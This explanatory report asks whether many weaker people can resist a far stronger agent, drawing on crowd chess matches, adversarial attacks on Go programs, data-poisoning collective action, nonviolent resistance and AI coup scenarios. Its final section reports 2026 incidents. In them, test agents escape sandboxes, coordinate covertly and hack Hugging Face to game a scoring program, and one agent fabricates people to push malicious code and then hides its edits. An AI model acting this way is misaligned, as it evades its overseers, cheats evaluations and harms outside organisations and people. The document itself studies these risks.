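*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates the number of voters in Kasparov's game. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports 508,000 votes in Carlsen's game, or about 16,000 for each of the 32 moves. In both games, only about one player in ten voted on a typical move.

The larger crowd got the better result, but other matches don't follow that pattern. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record* that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a crowd of nearly 70,000 on the same site. Carlsen drew with the readers of a Norwegian newspaper in 2002, when he was 11, and beat a national television audience in 2014, when he was world champion. The crowds may also be getting stronger because more people play chess well. An American master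 on the team that played Carlsen expected such games to end in draws for this reason, according to Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025).

In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen attributes the crowd's strong resistance in 1999 to the way it organised itself. An earlier crowd had lost badly to another world champion, Anatoly Karpov. In the Kasparov game, Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American who was one of the crowd's four advisers, read the public forum and collected its best ideas. She published them as a tree of possible moves and replies, so people could see which lines others had already refuted. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, and the crowd played every move she recommended from the 10th to the 50th.

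On move 51, Krush's recommendation narrowly lost the vote, and some participants claimed to have voted many times for the winner. Microsoft, which ran the event, replied that this was impossible. Martin Sims, a participant, then alone cast 5% of the votes for a move that gave away the queen. On move 58, an email problem delayed Krush's advice, and the crowd chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly.

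In the 1999 defeat, the voters probably made the decisive mistake on move 54, when they followed Krush's advice. Marko and Haworth report that a move another adviser had recommended would probably have saved the game. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) instead blames the defeat on voters who ignored the best advice at a key moment. They did ignore it, but the position was already lost by move 58. Relying on Krush as the sole coordinator had worked for forty moves, but it also led the voters to adopt her mistake.

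### How much ability the crowd had to make up

The gap between Kasparov and his strongest opponents was smaller than the gap between him and the average voter. Chess ratings convert a difference in strength into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. A player rated d points below the opponent can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who corresponded with her. At normal playing speed, Krush could therefore expect to score 9% to 15% against Kasparov, and Khalifman about 30%. The commenter thought that three weaker grandmasters analysing together, with a day for each move, would be favourites to beat Kasparov. He credited the play to a few experts and thought the thousands of voters mattered only because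 they followed the experts. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions through Krush.

The crowd had helpers who were not far below the champion, and slow play favoured them. If an opponent were rated 800 points above the best helper, the rating formula would put that helper's expected score at 1%. The best chess programs probably lead any human by about this much, so a crowd without programs of its own would have little hope against them, however many people joined.

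The rules on chess programs therefore matter for judging the 2025 result. Chess.com's general *Fair Play Policy* forbids automated analysis of games in progress but allows exceptions. Some voters may have broken it, but they do not seem to have controlled the vote. On move 5, 35% of voters chose a move that a program would have rejected because it lost a piece at once, and the move failed by only 700 votes.

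The random starting position also deprived Carlsen of one of his usual strengths, prepared openings, but it stopped the crowd from copying good openings out of books. The draw is therefore good evidence that organised amateurs with expert help can hold a human champion to a draw in a slow game, but weak evidence about an opponent with a much larger advantage.

### What a vote adds up and what it loses

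In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that voting can turn many slightly informed opinions into one reliable answer. If 10,001 people choose between two moves, and each independently has a 51% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 49% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) points out that a vote among slightly misinformed people can be much less accurate than any one of them.

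Voters in the chess crowds were far from independent. In 1999, 90% to 95% of them saw only the moves that the official advisers recommended, so their thousands of votes contained much less information than the same number of independent votes would have. Voting still protected the crowd from scattered mistakes. If 3,000 people vote at random among 30 moves, each move gets about 100 of their votes. If another 2,000 people split 1,200 to 800 between the better and worse of two sensible moves, the better one wins by about 1,300 to 900. The 2.4% of votes that went to illegal moves on one turn in 1999 therefore did little harm. A mistake is dangerous when many people make it at once, as happened with the blunder on move 5 in 2025.

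A vote also discards the reasons behind people's choices. Someone who analysed a position for six hours counts as much as someone who glanced at it. The crowd may start one plan and vote for a different one the next day, and no voter has to reconcile the two.

Dane Mattson, one of the coaches in the 2025 game against Magnus Carlsen, describes his team's approach in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, written under the name Fischwitsch. The organised players first listed moves to avoid. They also agreed on replies to Carlsen's likely moves before he made them, because a move that led early in the voting tended to attract more votes. On move 12 the crowd ignored them and pushed a pawn that they had warned against pushing for several turns. The coaches thought this was a disaster and Carlsen was pleased at first, but he later realised that it was a good move.

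Small groups can combine their members' reasons as well as their choices. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) compared individual estimates with answers that groups agreed on after discussion. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual estimates. People resisting an AI might do better if several small groups each worked out a plan and compared plans before asking everyone to act. However, the experiment had no opponent trying to mislead the groups. Kasparov had the advantage of reading the crowd's discussion, and an AI could both read such discussions and join them under thousands of false names.

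### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

The crowd in 2025 drew by playing sound chess, but a weaker side can also beat a stronger one by finding a weakness that has little to do with ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

Researchers trained other programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. In the 2023 version of the study, these programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although an amateur could beat the programs themselves. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it treated a large ring of its own stones as safe, did not respond to the threat, and lost the whole ring.

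The same method worked against other superhuman Go programs that the researchers had not trained against, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, would have had almost no chance against such a program in a normal game. In early 2023 he used the method to win 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

Training KataGo on examples of the attack did not remove the weakness. In 2024 Tseng, McLean, Pelrine, Wang and Gleave tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained one program on positions made by hand to show the weakness, put another through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and built a third with a different kind of neural network. Some of these programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80% to 90% of their games against them, mostly with variants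 of the same idea.

No one seems to have published evidence since then of a Go program that withstands a newly trained attacker. Researchers also don't appear to have published tests of the best programs of 2026, so it is uncertain whether those programs still have the weakness.

The attackers could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, an advantage that people facing an AI might lack. If each attempt to find a weakness has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95), compared with 1% for someone who gets only one. A trick that works will also keep working if the program does not change.

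An agent that adapts falls between these cases. If it learns from each attack, people must find a new weakness every time. In the 2024 study, the researchers attacked each defended program after its training had ended, so they could adapt to a program that could no longer change. An AI that could change during an attack might remove that advantage. It could also hide how it would behave in the encounter that mattered.

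### Steering a system through its data

Many AI systems learn from data that ordinary people supply, which gives those people some influence over what the systems learn. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this idea to work on "data leverage", in which users withhold their data or coordinate changes to it. Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic gave this idea a mathematical form in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023).

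In their model, a company trains a program on data from a population, and a share α of that population agrees on a plan. Suppose that the program reads CVs and predicts each person's profession. The members add an unusual symbol to their CVs and describe themselves as software engineers. They want the program to learn that anyone who uses the symbol is a software engineer. Their success, S, is the chance that the trained program gives this answer for a random person who adds the symbol. The paper proves that

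S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε).

The bound depends on three things besides the size of the collective:

- ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the symbol.
- Δ measures how strongly those ordinary CVs point to some other profession. It is at most 1.
- ε measures how far the program falls short of the best predictions its data would allow. It is 0 for an optimal learner.

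Suppose 1% of the writers of 100,000 CVs join, and one ordinary CV in 1,000 contains the symbol. The program then receives 1,000 CVs that pair the symbol with software engineering, and 99 ordinary ones that also contain it. Even if all 99 pair it with the same other profession (Δ = 1), the bound for an optimal learner is 1 − 99/1,000, or about 90%. With an ε of 0.05, it falls to about 85%.

Because the result depends on shares rather than absolute numbers, a small group can succeed even on a very large platform if its signal is rare enough. In the same example, a 90% guarantee needs a collective of about 1%. If only one ordinary CV in 10,000 contained the symbol, 0.1% would be enough. This threshold is very different in kind from the share of a population needed to bring down a regime, because the members are changing one association inside a program, not overcoming its owner.

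A better learner is also easier to steer in this model, since the guarantee improves as ε falls. A program that learned perfectly from its data would learn the false association perfectly too. This holds only as long as the program treats the data as genuine.

### Tests with CVs and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, with more than 2,000 training runs of a language model. Members of a collective inserted a rare character into their text at regular intervals. When they could also choose the label attached to their CVs, a collective of well under 1% was usually enough to make the model give the answer the members wanted. According to the theory, the collective must be larger if members can change only the text.

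In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated a group of fans who wanted a music service to recommend a song by a little-known artist. Each fan added the song to a playlist at a position the group chose, such as next to a rare song, because the program had few other examples to learn from there. Groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs changed little.

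The fans in this test were simulated, but real fans have tried something similar. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a report on Taylor Swift's fans, who in 2021 shared tips on how to make an old recording of her album *Fearless* disappear after she released a new one. A live service can respond to such a campaign, but in both research tests the company trained its program on whatever it received.

### Several groups and learners that respond

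A population facing a dominant agent would probably contain many groups with different aims. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) had two groups try to influence the same program at once. A group that succeeded on its own could lose as much as 75% of its effect when the second group also acted, even if neither meant to obstruct the other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) provides a theory of such cases, in which success depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) also addresses this problem.

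Mistakes by a group's own members can also make it less successful. In experiments for *Sync or Sink*, members who followed the plan inaccurately could reduce a group's success from 100% to just under 60%. A group twice as large as another but four times as error-prone could do worse, so recruiting more people helps only if they can carry out the plan accurately.

Some groups also face the free-riding problem. When couriers for the delivery company DoorDash agreed to decline low-paying orders, the company offered those orders to other couriers for slightly more. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the campaign and found that couriers gained on average, but that when too many couriers were competing for work, participants could end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

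The way a company trains its program can also weaken collective action, even if no one intends it to. *Crowding Out The Noise* examines differential privacy, a training method that protects individuals' privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the trained program and adding random noise. When a company uses this method, a collective needs more members to have the same effect.

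A company that wanted to stop a collective could look for its signal. In the example with 100,000 CVs, a rare symbol appearing in 1,000 of them would be easy to notice and remove. The members could choose a more ordinary signal, such as a common phrase. But if one ordinary CV in 100 already contained the phrase, the collective would need to be about 9% of the population instead of 1% for the bound to give the same 90% guarantee. A more capable learner can therefore force the collective to be larger by spotting unusual patterns better. It might also infer that people were coordinating and discount what they said, which the mathematical model does not allow for.

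### Advantages that a vastly more capable agent would remove

In all these cases, the stronger party had to keep interacting on terms that gave the weaker side a chance. Carlsen could not make a second move while the crowd discussed its reply. KataGo had to play the opponents that beat it, and the recommendation program could learn only from the data its owner supplied. A dominant AI might act several times before people had finished one vote. It might also stop learning from them, either by generating its own data or by no longer updating itself once it had learned enough.

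The weaker parties in these cases could also fail and try again. Karpov easily beat one crowd, but a better-organised crowd still got to play Kasparov, and researchers could discard every attack on KataGo that didn't work. People might not get another attempt after a serious failure against an AI that could seize a power grid or disable those who resisted.

The goals were also modest. Carlsen lost half a point in an exhibition game, and the music service recommended one song more often. None of these opponents was defending its own existence or control. Steering what a system learns also falls far short of constraining what it does, since a program that misclassifies a CV still does everything else its owner wants.

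People could divide the work as the 1999 crowd did, with a few finding the answer and many others carrying out a simple task. A powerful AI might still try to identify those few, so several independent groups would be safer than the single coordinator that crowd depended on.

If people had an exact copy of the AI on isolated computers, they could also prepare by testing it many times before facing the original. This would help only if the AI did not behave differently when it recognised a test and the original had not changed much since they made the copy.

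## The record of mass resistance to human rulers

A ruler who faces a crowd may lose his position or his life, while a chess champion risks only half a point, and the ruler fights back. Campaigns against rulers are therefore better evidence of what many weak people can do to an opponent who resists.

### Foraging bands

The oldest pattern of resistance comes from societies without states. Adults in bands of a few dozen to a few hundred people live roughly as political equals, although the African great apes and humans in kingdoms and states have clear hierarchies. Boehm (1993) argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* that these bands stay equal because followers deliberately keep their leaders down. Other anthropologists had attributed the equality to circumstances, such as a nomadic life in which nobody can pile up wealth.

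The severest political rebuke is to remove a leader, and the last resort is to kill him. Boehm's examples include a Yaruro chief in South America whose people killed him for making his own deals with outsiders, and !Kung communities in southern Africa that executed extremely aggressive men. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one person could kill by stealth at little risk. The record therefore includes both of Hobbes's methods, secret machination and confederacy. But Boehm adds that a whole community can easily kill a leader when he has no bodyguards or loyal police, and an AI that could copy itself would have both.

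*On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (Gavrilets, 2012) models how such resistance could have evolved. In the model, a bully tries to take something from its owner, and a third individual decides whether to help the owner. The helper can benefit too, because a bully who keeps winning leaves more offspring at everyone else's expense. An inherited tendency to help victims spreads only if coalitions are highly efficient in fights against bullies.

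Suppose that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and that the bully is three times as strong as the owner or a potential helper. The owner alone wins 25% of fights. If a helper adds her strength, they win 40%, and if teamwork makes the pair four times as strong as one person, they win 57%. Against a bully 100 times as strong as either of them, that pair would win only about 4% of fights, and the helper would have little reason to risk injury.

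Bands also have the advantage of being small, which humanity lacks. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* reaches the conclusion in its title using the hawk-dove game, a standard model of contests between aggressive and yielding players. Evidence about large populations has to come from states.

### Counting campaigns

The best-known evidence is a dataset that the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built to compare nonviolent and armed uprisings. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) describes 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns use methods such as strikes, boycotts, protests and sit-ins.

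Chenoweth and Stephan drew the nonviolent campaigns on their list from the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements, checked them against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what was missing. They took the violent campaigns mainly from existing lists of civil wars and insurgencies, one of which included only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included.

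A campaign counts as a full success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and discernibly affected the outcome. The Greek resistance to the Nazis does not count as a full success, because Germany withdrew mainly for other reasons. India's independence movement counts as a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019. The 565 campaigns that had ended by then had these results:

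| Result | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference to participation. Far more people will stay home from work than will take up arms, and a larger movement causes more disruption and reaches more of the regime's own supporters. Campaigns for secession are an exception. In the original data, none of the nonviolent ones succeeded, and only 4 of the 41 violent ones did.

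The political scientist Alexei Anisin objects that the dataset leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. *3.5% rule*, an encyclopedia article, reports that he also thinks it overlooks unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, which was pivotal in some revolutions. It is plausible that failures are missing, because historians write less about movements that fizzled out. But there would have to be about 96 unrecorded failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list to bring their success rate down from 51% to the 26% for violent campaigns. Armed groups that the authorities crushed before 1,000 people died are probably missing too, which makes violence look more successful than it was.

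Chenoweth and colleagues have since corrected the data several times. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, by Chenoweth and Kang, presents a wider set of 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, including campaigns that sought only reform. This set relies on English-language sources, so it probably still misses many obscure failures.

In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) used a different dataset of campaigns for democracy. They also found that transitions to democracy were more likely after nonviolent campaigns, and found no such association for violent ones. But they warn that reclassifying even a few campaigns can change comparisons of success rates.

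### The 3.5% figure

Chenoweth noticed that campaigns almost never failed once 3.5% of the population took part in a peak event, and presented the figure in a 2013 TED talk. Activists adopted it as a target. The same share of eight billion people would be 280 million, far fewer than the 5.6 billion in the regime-change example with a strength of 0.7.

A movement can fail even if 3.5% of the population joins it. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) calls the rule a description of past movements and not necessarily a prescription. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population joined at its peak, and the Center for American Progress lists Brunei in 1962 as a second exception. Reaching 3.5% is also unnecessary, since most successful movements never did.

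The 3.5% figure may also reflect reverse causation. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) raises the question of when so many people would be able to protest peacefully at all. Perhaps they can do so mainly where the regime is already weak. In the regime-change model described earlier, people attack when they estimate that the regime is weak, so the weakest regimes face the largest crowds. Historical data would then show large crowds winning, even though a strong regime could survive a crowd of the same size.

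Chenoweth replies that most regimes use brute force against mass movements, and that nonviolent campaigns still do better than violent ones after researchers control for regime type, repression and military capacity. Regimes also tend to look weak only in hindsight. Observers thought Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan was immovable until a movement toppled it in 2019. These are good answers to the claim that nonviolence works only against weak rulers, but they don't show that 3.5% of the population would be enough against a ruler whom few people dared to oppose. They give even less reason to expect the same percentage to work against an AI.

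### Fewer successes since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s and less than 34% of the time from 2010 to 2019. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8%. In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline in nonviolent success mainly to the movements themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and in Chenoweth's view organisers relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes.

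Dahl and colleagues tested explanations of this kind over a longer period. They counted a transition when a country's score on an index of electoral democracy rose above 0.4 out of 1 during a campaign or in the two years after it. Mass campaigns made such transitions more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. The decline is fairly robust, since it would largely disappear only if about ten of the campaigns that failed since 2010 had succeeded.

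Dahl and colleagues' data do not support the explanation that campaigns became less effective because they were too small. Campaigns were shrinking while they were most effective and grew again after 2010. Physical repression doesn't fit the decline either, since it was lower in the 2010s than in the 1980s. Dahl and colleagues think the decline more likely depends on whether a ruler's allies have reasons to abandon him and accept reform. Foreign support affects those reasons, but they concede that this is hard to test.

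For most of the twentieth century, mass campaigns made rulers more likely to fall, even when democracy did not follow. In Sudan, the army that removed Bashir promised a transition and then took back control in 2021. Likewise, if people shut down one dangerous AI, its owners or a rival company might soon start another.

### How crowds defeat rulers

A crowd defeats a ruler when the people he depends on stop obeying him, and rarely by overpowering him. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators who wanted President Slobodan Milošević to resign. According to Chenoweth's account in Harvard Magazine, some officers did so because they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd.

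Other groups can matter as much as the police. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In the Philippines in 1986, people who rejected Ferdinand Marcos's claim to have won the election held a general strike, boycotted his friends' businesses and withdrew their money from state-controlled banks. Part of the army rebelled, and civilians surrounded the rebels' barracks to shield them from troops still loyal to Marcos. The United States, which had backed Marcos, flew him into exile.

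Rulers have learned from such defeats. Chenoweth says they now harden soldiers and police against sympathy for protesters, purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt, and sometimes leave the worst repression to outsiders. Defections by security forces have become rarer. In Bahrain, the clearest exception to the 3.5% figure, Saudi Arabia supplied troops, who were less likely to have relatives among the protesters.

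The number of protesters may therefore matter less than whom they persuade. Research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking suggests that even very small movements can win big if they target the ruler's supporters who are most likely to waver and set off a cascade of defections. This fits the laboratory finding that a beneficiary's promise to resist matters more than a victim's.

### What changes when AI does the work

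A ruler who could replace his helpers with AI would have less to fear from their refusal. Suppose that he needs 60% of the work of his army, police and civil service to stay in power. If AI does a share *a* of that work and a share *r* of the human staff refuse orders, he falls when

r × (1 − a) > 0.4.

| Share of the work done by AI | Share of human staff who must refuse |
|---|---|
| None | More than 40% |
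| 25% | More than 53% |
| 50% | More than 80% |
| 60% or more | Even all of them would not be enough |

In this example, the ruler is safe well before AI does all the work. The formula does not include the size of the crowd, so protesters can affect the result only by persuading staff to refuse. The example also assumes that one kind of work can make up for another. If nothing runs without the few people who repair the power lines, their refusal alone could still remove him from power.

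Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this reasoning to a small group, or even one person, who uses AI to seize power. They think that the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk. Their argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They describe three dangers:

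- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves, so that nobody else could match their planning or their weapons.

One objection is that the plotters would have to trust the AI. A reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people attempting such a coup could not easily use other humans to control the AI, and so would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but someone who wrongly believed the AI was loyal would go ahead, and the public could end up facing a dominant AI instead of a dictator.

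The plan also depends on having either machines that can do soldiers' work or enough soldiers who obey. Until such machines exist, troops can refuse as the Serbian police did. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how past rulers kept power and on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to make rules against using AI in coups, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones. An AI that refused to help with a coup would be refusing as the police in Belgrade did. Unlike the police, copies of the AI would probably all obey or all refuse, so one successful act of tampering could make them all obey.

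### Taxpayers and workers

Rulers also need people's money and labour. Some states rich in oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens because they do not rely on them for income, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025) draw on this pattern in *The Intelligence Curse* and expect governments and companies that replace workers with AI to face the same incentives.

Even a selfish government would spend 100 on a child's education if it later collected an extra 150 in tax from the adult's higher earnings. If AI did most jobs and the extra tax fell to 30, the government would lose 70 on every child it educated. It would also lose less from a general strike. A ruler could use income from AI to buy off opponents, as rulers do with foreign aid or oil money in Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's model.

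Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and generous public services. But it was already a democracy when it found oil, and its politicians still had to win votes. This suggests that institutions can protect people who are no longer needed economically, if those institutions already exist and those in power keep obeying them. Drago and Laine themselves think that people can avoid the curse by reshaping the incentives.

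Another reply is that everyone could own shares in the machines and live on the dividends. In the earlier essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine answers that his concern includes humanity's collective position and whether society could still change, and that inequality between people is not his main worry. Dividends would not restore the power to strike, and a shareholder's claim is worth something only while those who control the machines respect it.

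### A loss without a single attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup or a hostile AI. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, audiences and citizens. If AI took over these roles one by one, each system would have less reason to respond to human wishes, and changes in one would speed up changes in the others. For example, a company might replace its staff to keep up with competitors, then use its profits to lobby for rules that suited automated firms.

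*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness because millions of people who lost their jobs might vote for restrictions, go on strike or block data centres while they still could, which would interrupt that progress.

It is uncertain whether they would act in time. The first workers AI replaces need help from those who still have jobs, but those workers may think they are safe, like the second victim in the model by Che and colleagues. When people lose influence slowly, there is also no single act that everyone would recognise as a violation, and the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model need such an act before they can boycott together.

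The decline of democracies offers a partial comparison. According to Harvard Magazine, political scientists at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden studied 96 episodes of democratic erosion between 1900 and 2019 and found that nearly 70% ended in authoritarian rule. Most countries whose democracies broke down in recent decades eventually recovered, but their rulers still depended on human soldiers, officials and workers throughout. If AI had taken over most of that work, people who wanted to restore democracy would have had much less labor and cooperation to withhold.

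## AI incidents and collective responses in 2025 and 2026

No ruler has yet replaced his staff with AI, but AI agents have already attacked outside organisations without being told to. Developers, victims and testers published dated accounts of several incidents from the summer of 2026, which let readers compare how long people took to notice and to act.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of their ability to attack software, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Instead, they set up a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems and found ways onto the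 internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, and its repairs wipe the board |
| 8 July | Agents in the restarted tests build a new board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords and keys online and break into its servers |
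| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and the company starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. The investigators reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

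The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were trying to pass their test, in which 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Within hours they found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Most of the agents that joined at the peak of the attack were looking for information about that program so that they could trick it. The version OpenAI was running didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

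OpenAI had the first warning signs but did not connect them. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication in late May. OpenAI also had a program for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says the program's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked.

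Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and how AI agents then helped staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models the company tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. People defending themselves against a powerful AI may likewise need systems that no supplier can withdraw.

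Hugging Face still did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the attack, so a boycott would have had no target. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model always know which seller has wronged them, but the victim of an AI agent may have to wait for a developer to come forward.

### Copies that disagreed

The models in this report mostly treat a set of AI copies as a single agent that never disobeys itself. The agents in July were less united. Some read the board, described the attack as unethical and declined to take part. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. Agents also interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause. Most were copies of the same model, but they had different tasks and had seen different messages.

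The refusals didn't stop the attack. One agent paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

If agents trust each other's messages so readily, defenders might be able to stop an attack by posting false orders. This is unlikely to work for long, because OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training should make it harder for one rogue agent to recruit others and for outsiders to mislead a group that has already gone wrong.

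### A maintainer who refused

Two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, an agent in a British government test tried to deceive people directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

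In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, whose code volunteers can inspect and improve. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and invented several people to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, also suspicious, had opened the code only on an isolated system.

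One maintainer could block the change alone, so this defence did not need a crowd. But an agent can approach many projects and needs only one careless maintainer. If each maintainer independently had a 98% chance of rejecting a disguised attack, an agent that approached 100 projects would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than part of the test.

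AISI and OpenAI both took much longer to notice their incidents than to act on them. At AISI, the behaviour began on 25 July. The security team noticed unusual data traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. At OpenAI, the break-in happened on 11 July and the company's own alert came eight days later. OpenAI began stopping tests the same day as the alert.

People could act quickly because the agents ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled. In the regime-change model, such an agent has a strength close to zero, since a few employees can switch it off on their own. An agent that had copied itself to computers elsewhere could have kept running after OpenAI stopped the tests. The July incidents therefore do not show whether people could restrain an agent beyond its developer's control.

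Developers' control over their agents is becoming less certain. On 19 July, the day OpenAI began stopping the tests, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Axios reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

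### A model of why the agents attacked

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) uses the records of the Hugging Face incident to study how people could have prevented it. A mean field game is a model of a large population in which each member responds to the population's average behavior rather than to particular individuals. Here the population is the AI agents, and people appear only through the rules and safeguards they set.

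Each agent on the board already has the right answer but got it by cheating. It will score 1 if the scoring program accepts the answer and 0 if not. The model uses these quantities:

- π is the probability, in the agent's opinion, that the program checks how it got the answer.
- ψ is the rate at which an attacker can alter the record of its own cheating.
- c is the extra value the agent places on the board's joint efforts to alter such records. It grows with the number of agents on the board.
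- η is the rate at which the agent expects attackers to be caught and given a score of 0.

If there is a check, an agent that alters the record gains 1, because it would otherwise fail. If there is no check, an agent that gets caught loses 1, because it would otherwise have passed. At any moment, attacking is therefore worthwhile if

π × (ψ + c) > (1 − π) × η.

The central theorem gives the belief needed to start an attack:

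π** = η / (η + ψ + c),

with c at its highest level, when the board is fullest. If π is at or below this threshold, the only equilibrium is one in which no agent attacks. If π is above it, some agent will attack, provided that its run falls within the period when the board is full enough.

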